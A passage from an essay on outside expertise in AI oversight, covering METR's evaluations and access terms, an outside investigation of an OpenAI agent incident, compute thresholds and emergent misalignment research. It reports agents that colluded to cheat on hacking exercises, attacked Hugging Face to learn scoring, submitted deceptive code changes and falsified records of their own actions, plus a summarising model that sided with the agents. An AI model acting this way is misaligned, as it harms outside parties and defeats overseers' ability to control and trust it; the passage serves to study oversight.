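But any company could leave the exercise without METR announcing it, until the company approved the use of its non-public information. The report therefore names only the four companies that stayed, and a reader cannot tell whether a fifth withdrew, perhaps because it disliked its private report.

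Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admitted that this judgement was subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any notice in the text. METR said it knew of no unflagged redactions that mattered to its conclusions.

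METR also disclosed that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although someone choosing between their safety practices would want those comparisons. It left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. Most careful authors would do the same, but METR listed these omissions among the effects of needing good relations with the companies, since the assessment depended on their goodwill.

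Some later evaluations had weaker terms. For the Sol evaluation a month later, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post. Both sides understood informally that the review was for confidential material, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR signed off on the final text.

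Some of the companies' caution is understandable, because an outside group that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believed they had reached no sensitive information. Evaluators who want more access will need to be good at security as well as testing.

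### Three weeks inside

The one on-site check in the Frontier Risk Report came from a separate project, which an Anthropic employee had proposed and METR (2026) described in March. David Rein of METR spent three weeks examining some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing the AI agents its staff use. Anthropic gave him substantial access to the relevant systems and information, and its employees answered questions and commented on his work throughout.

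OpenAI held a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a visit by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. The visitors could read OpenAI's internal code and documentation, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. Their 61-page report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff remains internal. Both exercises found previously unknown weaknesses. METR judged that none of those at Anthropic severely undermined the main claims in the company's published report on sabotage risk.

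Three weeks, or about fifteen working days, is much shorter than the decade Collins spent among the physicists, or even the year or two an ordinary fieldworker spends. By Collins's standard, nobody could acquire interactional expertise in a new field during a visit this short.

The visitors already knew the wider field, though. Collins started as a sociologist and had to learn the physics along with everything else, whereas an evaluator arrives knowing how language models work, how agents fail and how programmers organise a large body of code. In the fractal model, the company is a small field inside one the visitor already belongs to, and most of the larger field's language carries over. The visitors also came to do a piece of work, and they could read the code themselves.

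A newcomer still has to learn things specific to the company, such as what the internal systems are called and which documents are out of date. Staff may describe a safeguard as it is supposed to work, so the newcomer needs to know them well enough to tell who can explain how it works in practice. When an engineer says that a gap is well known and somebody is fixing it, the newcomer has to judge whether the fix will come soon, or at all. This is domain-specific discrimination on the scale of a single company. Someone skilled in machine learning could probably learn enough of it in three weeks to examine one system, if staff were available to answer questions, as they were at Anthropic. Three weeks seems much too short to learn how a company of thousands decides what to build, or which of its official safety commitments the researchers take seriously.

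Such knowledge also goes out of date quickly. The visitors to OpenAI examined its monitoring as it stood on the day they arrived and did not assess changes already in progress. An evaluator's understanding of a company's monitoring may be wrong by the time the report is finished, whereas Collins's answer about underground detectors took years to become outdated.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes a later, longer assessment at Anthropic, in which a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was accelerating the company's research. The team examined internal performance data, figures on staffing and computing power, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Its central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined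 tasks at about twice the previous pace, but the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks.

More time with the staff did not remove the uncertainty, because the staff shared it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to read it.

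The terms had improved in one respect, since METR could now disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Anthropic let METR publish its broadest conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disagrees with Anthropic about whether they had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, which METR thinks is plausible. METR had seen enough evidence to dispute Anthropic's reading of its own rule, but readers of the review have much less evidence for judging the dispute.

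## The outside investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 agent incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym when about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them had begun exchanging messages and working together to cheat. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the exercises were scored.

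Within weeks, OpenAI let three outside researchers onto its premises to study what the agents had done. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page account and the researchers published a 91-page one (Fortune, 2026). The researchers had unusually good access to the evidence, but they could not choose what to investigate.

### Six days on the premises

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes in detail the terms under which the investigators worked. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, who had doubted OpenAI's conclusions about gpt-oss the year before, was from Redwood Research and worked under contract with METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started that evening. They had planned two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August and again for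 15 and 16 August.

The agreement covered events from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. It confined the investigators to seven questions:

- which models took part, and whether OpenAI was using them internally or only testing them;
- what instructions the agents had;
- what the agents did, and in what order;
- how the agents reasoned, and how their reasoning changed;
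- whether they took active steps to conceal what they did;
- whether they collaborated, and how;
- whether the exercises themselves contributed to the misbehaviour.

OpenAI requested the last question, and the answer was largely yes. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the required way, and agents given an impossible task searched widely for ways to cheat.

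The investigators worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and from about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had never meant to release that model, had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers could not use it either. The other 5% or so of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating had spoiled METR's time-horizon estimate in June.

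Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of words that a language model processes), so the investigators used Sol to read them, at an estimated cost of $400,000. OpenAI provided this use of Sol for free, but METR took no payment for the work.

### What changed between the visits

OpenAI gave the investigators more data on each visit, so their successive drafts provide a rough test of whether they had lacked skill or information.

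| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Nothing with confidence, because they did not know what the data left out |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Much more about the agents' reasoning, but they warned that most of the relevant activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A detailed history of the agents' joint projects, based on more than 90% of the activity on the main message board |

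OpenAI had chosen the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how much this search had missed, the investigators took 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the author of only three. OpenAI's staff searched more thoroughly and found six. The staff then repeated this with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. This confirmed the investigators' suspicion that much was missing, and OpenAI put together the much larger set for the third visit.

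With that set, the investigators traced 93 of another 100 messages to a particular action by a particular agent, and believed they had found the agent behind six more. They also found that agents had falsified records of their own actions in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the falsified entries they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

The same three people went from no firm conclusions to a detailed history in less than three weeks. This progress came partly from the extra data and partly from better methods and more conversations with staff. They learned about the falsified records only on the third visit, so they would have missed one of their main findings if they had stopped after the planned two days.

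### An AI model as the reader

Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read selected passages themselves and checked what they could, but they had to accept much of the rest. Some of it was wrong. For example, Sol left a large amount of data out of an early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but nobody could have read so much in six days.

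Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-looking description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI reader, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because other agents had approved the change. The investigators saw no evidence that either reader was lying, but they could not rule it out, and Sol was one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

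A reader inclined to excuse the agents would be least reliable on the reassuring findings. Sol's scans found many agents reasoning about how to get past automated security checks, but only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, which is some support for the result. But such a reader might have reported the same thing even if the agents had been more deceptive, and an early scan for deception had already missed the falsified records. The count of 700 attackers seems safer, since such a reader would be more likely to miss participants than to invent them.

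The investigators had the skill to recognise a misleading summary when they read the transcript behind it, but had time to do this for only a small share of the material. OpenAI's staff had the same volume of text to read, so working at the company would not have solved the problem.

### Talking to the staff

Some of the investigators' gaps were in ordinary knowledge of OpenAI's systems. They had to ask how the company had assembled its data sets and whether other parts of the same storage contained messages. An OpenAI researcher went through the remaining 18.8 million entries with them and helped confirm that these did not look like deliberate communication. OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 agent actions so that the investigators could test the method they had built for dating such actions. As on METR's three-week visits, people who already knew the field could fill such gaps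 quickly.

The agents' own language was harder to learn, because they wrote to one another in long strings of capitals and abbreviations that made little sense without the surrounding transcript. The investigators first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the joint projects. They did not learn until the third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work.

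A newcomer to a laboratory often makes this sort of mistake, and an experienced colleague corrects it in conversation. Nobody had that much experience in this case, since even OpenAI's researchers had been studying the messages for only a few weeks and were still revising their own account. They probably had a much greater advantage over outsiders in explaining how OpenAI had trained the agents.

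One researcher remarked that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from one another. An outsider would struggle to learn this without talking to staff. But the investigators could not pursue this explanation because the origins of the behaviour were outside the agreed scope.

### The questions left out

The agreement also excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how good OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and after 13 July they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems, but the investigation covered neither.

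The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. An inquiry into the delay would have been a good test of whether METR was right in June to be reassured by OpenAI's internal monitoring.

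The investigators were limited by a lack of authority, and more expertise would not have helped. They knew what else they wanted to ask, since METR had published its own list of questions on 28 July, the day before the agreement. Six of the seven questions closely resembled ones on METR's list, which also covered the wider pattern, the potential for worse behaviour and the role of training.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for starting with a narrow inquiry. Its own investigation was unfinished, and METR had suggested that a limited inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. The investigators established those facts within a month. But the questions excluded from the first inquiry would have to wait for a later one, and OpenAI would again decide whether to allow it.

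### Whether an invited investigator is independent

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside investigators' report. The private version quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise in the report.

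OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and the investigators revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. METR usually needs to stay on good terms with AI companies, and the investigators admit they also worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. This worry influenced some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, though they stand by their substantive conclusions.

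Critics reply that nobody who works on these terms can be independent. OpenAI set the questions, supplied the evidence and could refuse to invite the same investigators again. Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, says intellectual property does not justify limiting access. She points out that inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose owners also have secrets to protect.

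The free use of Sol is a weaker reason for suspicion, because METR could probably have paid for the computing. It announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. But it could not have bought the transcripts if OpenAI had refused to share them.

The best defence of the arrangement is the quality of the report it produced. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) found the outsiders' report far more revealing and alarming than OpenAI's own account, which he thought mostly confirmed what people already knew and contained little self-reflection. Without the outsiders' report, the public would have had mainly OpenAI's version of how its agents behaved.

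METR had better terms for the Frontier Risk Report, but it has also worked on worse ones. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to redact or veto their review. Anthropic did neither, and METR expects different terms in future.

Disclosing the terms helps readers decide which parts of a report to trust. Investigators who depend on a company's goodwill have reason to be gentle with it, so the findings that embarrass OpenAI, such as the scale of the agents' collaboration, are fairly easy to believe. The critics have a better case when they worry about emphasis, because readers can see a marked redaction but cannot tell where the investigators softened a sentence. The two reports also do not independently confirm the same facts, since OpenAI acknowledges in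 its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment informed its own analysis.

Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra has since argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that more of the evidence should be public. She thinks it is too early to talk of outsiders "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. The companies seldom make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. If other researchers could examine the evidence, less would depend on the independence of three people. But the raw transcripts of this incident would be hard to publish because they contain hacking methods and OpenAI's secrets.

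### The access METR asked for

On 28 July, METR proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of incidents in which agents defy their developers or users, and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them closely. METR had already counted 44 such incidents across the industry. The table compares the access METR asked for, as The Decoder describes it, with what the investigators got at OpenAI.

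| Access METR proposed | Access in the OpenAI investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of Sol, but not of the main model |
| Read complete transcripts, or use the environments in which the agents worked | Nearly complete transcripts for the main message board, by the third visit |
| Interview staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | None, since the role of training was out of scope |
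| Remove parts of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes | None, for the same reason |

The first and last two kinds of access would help investigators explain why the agents behaved as they did. A transcript may show an agent deciding to help its peers, but only experiments on the model or its training can establish what made that decision likely. Investigators would need practical experience of training models to design such experiments, whereas conversation and careful reading were enough for much of the work in August. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

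Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies before anything goes wrong, with access equivalent to an employee's. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught this incident, which arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators would already know the systems and the staff, so they would not have to spend the first days of an inquiry finding out how the company stores its data. But they would depend even more on the company's goodwill. Apollo also has an interest in the proposal, because it has been taking steps to become such an evaluator.

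### Legal powers

Neither proposal would help much if a company refused to cooperate. The commentators Arnold and Llerena said that, as far as they knew, only people with OpenAI's consent had examined the incident. Common Dreams reported that they want a federal body that can compel companies to produce documents and testimony, and that can work with outside experts such as METR. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States. Under the statute on GovInfo, the board can hold hearings, put witnesses under oath and subpoena evidence.

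After the attack, U.S. Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer, Fortune (2026) reported in September. According to the same article, European law requires developers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two. The first account of an incident would still come from the company itself.

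The US Senate held a hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September. METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that policymakers needed reliable, factual information about what AI systems had done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that in November, lawmakers from both parties proposed a board to review cyber and AI incidents.

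An investigator with a subpoena could have asked how OpenAI trained the agents and why it took so long to identify them, and could have sought access to the main model, which OpenAI said it had encrypted, not destroyed. But legal powers would not have shortened the transcripts or made Sol more reliable at reading them. They might also have made engineers less open, because someone under oath, with a lawyer present, is less likely to volunteer a half-formed idea about why the agents worked together. A federal board would need people who could recognise the importance of such a remark, as well as the authority to pursue it.

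## Governance analysts and the training-compute thresholds

Legislators who give a government powers over AI companies have to decide which companies and models those powers cover. Many governance analysts have recommended identifying the most powerful models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year had used less training compute than the threshold in California's law, and that outsiders had tended to overestimate the amount. It is easier to work out what these outsiders lacked than what METR's reviewers lacked, because the outsiders got a single number wrong, while the reviewers had to judge whole experiments.

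### Counting operations

Training adjusts a language model's weights, also called parameters, as the model works through a huge amount of text. Analysts often estimate the operations this takes with a rule of thumb,

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *C* is the training compute, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the text. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

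Models with more training compute have usually been more capable, and a developer can calculate a model's training compute before anyone tests it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes the EU AI Act's compute threshold, under which a general-purpose model may pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must then evaluate it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

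Advocates of these thresholds acknowledge that they do not directly measure danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", less direct than a model's abilities, which are also an imperfect proxy. It recommends against using compute alone for high-stakes decisions. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats a threshold as an initial filter and discusses why, when and how to update it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) accepts that much of the criticism is reasonable, but defends using compute mainly because it offers an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

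California's legislators conceded in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose a catastrophic risk and require another law (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

### How a fixed line falls behind

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computing. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. If a model needs *C*₀ operations today, a model of equal ability will need about

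*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ ÷ 6^*t*

after *t* years. Suppose that a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, safely above both lines, and other developers later set out to match it.

| Time since the first model | Operations needed to match it | Above California's line? | Above the EU's line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Six months | 8.2 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| One year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
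| Two years | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

If the first model was dangerous enough to regulate, so are the later ones, but they fall below California's threshold within five months and the EU's within two years. A company can also use the gains to build a better model. After a year, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would be about as good as one trained with 5.4 × 10²⁶ at the start, and it would still be below California's threshold.

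The table may exaggerate how soon a small developer could catch up. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his example, which uses made-up numbers, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Davidson has to guess how AI companies measure their own progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would show how much this effect of scale matters. A small developer also can't use improvements it doesn't know about, and companies keep many of them secret.

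### Anthropic's disclosure

Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) responds to an OpenAI proposal on how companies might limit the pace of AI development. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026).

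*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives a fuller account. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one training run. He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many of the models had used far less than 10²⁶ operations.

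Vladimir Nesov, a frequent commenter on the forum LessWrong, was one of the outsiders who had guessed too high. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, he explained why he had put the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. He had worked partly from the cost of running the models. An analyst who knows roughly what profit a company makes on its answers to customers, and how fully its chips are occupied, can use the running cost to estimate a model's size. They must then guess how much text the company used to train it.

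After the disclosure, Nesov looked for a set of assumptions that would give about a quarter of his original figure.

| | First estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the chips' capacity in use when the model runs | 0.6 to 0.7 | About 0.4 |
| Parameters active for each token | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training compute, by the rule of thumb | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

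No single assumption was far off. If the chips are idle more of the time, each answer costs more, so a smaller model can account for the same bill. Analysts also assume that a larger model was trained on proportionally more text, so estimated compute grows with the square of the model's size. Cutting the size by less than a third therefore halves the estimate, and halving the tokens per parameter halves it again.

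The training compute of the Opus 4 models is still unknown. Anthropic's statement covered "most" of its 2026 models, and Nesov thinks the strongest ones, Fable and Mythos, could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. California's threshold may therefore still apply to the models that matter most.

The commenters on the thread were more worried about international agreements to slow AI development. Some proposals would allow companies to publish their training methods, assuming that inspectors could watch every cluster of computers large enough to use those methods. If a frontier model needs fewer computers, more clusters are large enough to be dangerous, and a secret project is easier to hide. Nesov replied that the risk depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities require. He guessed that matching Anthropic's Fable 5 would still take about 10²⁶ operations, even with the improvements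 of 2026.

### Why the estimates were too high

Nesov's arithmetic was sound and required no experience of training a frontier model. Someone with that experience might have chosen better inputs, such as the number of tokens per parameter. But companies choose these inputs differently, so an engineer from one company could easily be wrong about another's choices.

Kaplan's remark that the estimates were typically too high suggests that analysts shared a mistaken assumption, probably that training runs had grown along with spending. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Such totals are useful to outsiders, but they don't show how the company divides the money between one large training run, thousands of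 experiments and serving customers.

More conversation with Anthropic's staff might have corrected the assumption. McCandlish evidently knew what outsiders believed and that it was wrong, and an analyst who often had lunch with people like him might have noticed that the published figures amused them. But that analyst would have been learning a secret, whereas the physicists Collins studied were not hiding basic facts such as the length of LIGO's arms. Nesov was already fluent in the subject. Within about a day of the company's one-sentence disclosure, he had identified which of his assumptions probably had to change and by how much, which someone without that fluency could not have done.

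The evidence therefore favours the simplest explanation, that the analysts lacked a number. One commenter's revision is a small sample, and he may have adjusted the wrong assumptions. But Anthropic clearly guards this kind of information, since it heavily redacted METR's autumn assessment. Even an analyst who knew METR's evaluators well and read everything they published would have had to guess it.

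Secrecy does not explain why California's threshold was fixed, though. The analysts did not write the law, but they knew enough to see the problem. Anyone who knew the published rate of efficiency gains could predict that the threshold would become outdated, and Heim and Koessler had already discussed how to update it.

### The companies' interest in the number

AI companies know the most about training compute, and they also have the most to gain or lose from where legislators set the threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, notes that the law relies on the companies to design their own safety practices because they hold much of the relevant expertise. It also counts the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions California still has to get right.

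Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53 before it passed. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators first added a revenue test of $100 million a year to the compute threshold to avoid overburdening small startups. According to a later Assembly analysis, they then responded to opposition by raising the revenue figure for large developers to $500 million, excluding models below the compute threshold and dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

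Anthropic's disclosure also supports a policy the company favours. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the compute threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. This would bring more of its own models under the law, so the disclosure doesn't look like an attempt to escape regulation. The lower threshold would presumably cover more of its competitors' models too. Anthropic chose when and how much to disclose, and it published a ceiling for most of its models instead of a figure for each. An analyst can use the ceiling while taking into account Anthropic's interest in the policy.

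Some analysts also go on to work for AI companies. The Carnegie report discloses that one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI since working on it. Such moves help analysts and companies understand each other, but they also give analysts who hope for such jobs a reason to be tactful.

### What is the case and what to do about it

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans divide public decisions about technology into a technical phase and a political phase. In the technical phase, people ask what is true, and Collins and Evans would leave this to those with contributory or interactional expertise in the subject, with or without certificates. In the political phase, people decide what to do, and an expert's preference counts no more than anyone else's. A committee may move back and forth between the phases in a single afternoon. Collins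 and Evans accept that values influence technical work, but they think participants should try not to let the outcome they want decide what they accept as fact.

Setting a compute threshold involves both a technical and a political phase. The technical questions include how much computing a model needs before it could help someone attack a power grid, and how fast that amount is falling. Even perfect answers would not determine where to set the threshold. Suppose everyone agreed that one in fifty of the models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations could do serious harm. Legislators would still have to decide whether to burden the developers of the other 49. The EU chose a lower threshold than California and attached more extensive duties to it, which could reflect a different attitude to risk as easily as a different view of the technology. California's revenue test was also a political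 choice, because a model is no less dangerous when its developer has little revenue.

#### Where interactional expertise helps

Analysts most need interactional expertise when they have to foresee how a developer could satisfy a rule without becoming any safer. For example, a developer can use distillation, which means training a small model on a larger model's answers. The small model then needs fewer operations to reach the same level than it would alone. Legislators have to decide whether to count the larger model's operations, and they will not think of this unless somebody tells them that developers use distillation. Nesov suspects that Anthropic made one of its Opus models partly by distillation.

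The dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic over what to measure instead of compute is a harder test. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before it undergoes reinforcement learning. A lower loss generally means a better model. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit.

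His first objection takes almost no specialist knowledge to follow. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and its o3 model a loss of 0.902, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. But o3 was more capable, scoring 149 to GPT-4.5's 137 on an index of abilities, because OpenAI had improved it through reinforcement learning. Anthropic compiled the index, which is a reason to treat the scores with some caution.

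Another objection is that a company could deliberately report a higher loss with almost no downside. Developers usually make smaller parameter updates towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A company near the limit could change this step to report a higher loss, then still use reinforcement learning to produce an equally good product. Customers would not notice, because they do not choose products by their pretraining loss. A lawyer working alone would probably miss this possibility, but an analyst could learn about it from someone who trains models and then ask whether the proposed rule specifies when to measure the loss. Only someone able to run the training could find out how much the change would raise the reported loss.

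#### Lawyers and legislators

Questions about a threshold also call for skills in law and the design of institutions, which people do not learn by talking to engineers. If the computing needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, who may change the threshold matters more than its initial value. The EU AI Act allows the European Commission to amend its threshold. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set the compute threshold for modified versions of covered models, according to ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. The drafters of SB 53 removed a provision letting the Attorney General make adjustments by regulation.

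Legislation can also help regulators get around developers' secrecy. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that SB 1047 would have placed duties on the companies that supply computing power, whereas SB 53 and RAISE cover only model developers. A supplier knows roughly how many chips a customer used and for how long. A regulator that could ask the supplier would not have to estimate training compute from the price of a chatbot's answers, as Nesov did, or wait for the developer to volunteer it.

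In November 2026, California published proposals for a stronger law. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) names four outside advisers. Three are professors who work on law, governance or the social study of technology, and the fourth is a former product leader at Google and Twitter. They are well placed to advise on institutions but would need to consult others about how developers train models. The proposals include independent testing at every stage of training, so a verifier might see the figures that analysts have had to guess.

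A governance analyst can work on such a law without having trained a frontier model, but they need enough fluency to know what a measurement leaves out, how a developer could shift it, and which numbers in a published estimate are guesses. They also need legal skill or a colleague who has it. In this case, a legal right to the companies' figures would have helped analysts more than additional training.

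#### What belongs to citizens

The California proposals would also let the state cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI. Citizens and their representatives should decide whether a state should have that power, and how much economic benefit to give up for a smaller chance of catastrophe, because knowledge of training compute does not entitle an analyst to decide how much risk other people should bear. Being affected does not, however, qualify someone to estimate training compute, just as the parents in the vaccine dispute could not tell what had caused their children's autism merely because it affected them.

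Analysts can still tell citizens which risks a law leaves out. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the July attack by OpenAI's agents, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake.

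## Outside researchers and the discovery of emergent misalignment

The governance analysts had to guess a number that Anthropic had not disclosed. Academic alignment researchers depend less on such disclosures, because they can train a model themselves and see what happens. In February 2025 a group from non-profits and universities reported that training a language model to write insecure code also led it to praise Nazis and suggest poisoning a user's husband. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. OpenAI and Anthropic then studied the effect with models and training methods unavailable to outsiders, who have since tested some of the laboratories' conclusions.

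### A model that marked itself down

Owain Evans left the University of Oxford in 2022 to start Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts how he, Jan Betley and their colleagues originally set out to study whether a model can describe habits it has learned. They fine-tuned models on examples of people who preferred a 50% chance of $100 to a guaranteed $50. The models then described their own decisions as "bold" and "risk-seeking", although the examples never mentioned risk.

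Next the team fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In each example, a user asked for something simple, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and no warning. The fine-tuned model rated the security of its own code at 15 out of 100 and its alignment at 40. Since models' descriptions of their own behavior had been fairly accurate so far, Betley and his colleagues wondered whether this one really was misaligned.

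Betley mentioned it to his wife, Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist at the Warsaw University of Technology, who suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe. The model refused, but it gave alarming answers when the team asked harmless questions, such as what to do when bored.

Fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's stronger models, gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected. On 48 preregistered questions, the rate was about 6%, which is probably the better guide to how common the behaviour was. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. Fine-tuning affected the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo less, and it hardly affected GPT-4o mini unless the prompt asked for code. The effect also appeared in open models.

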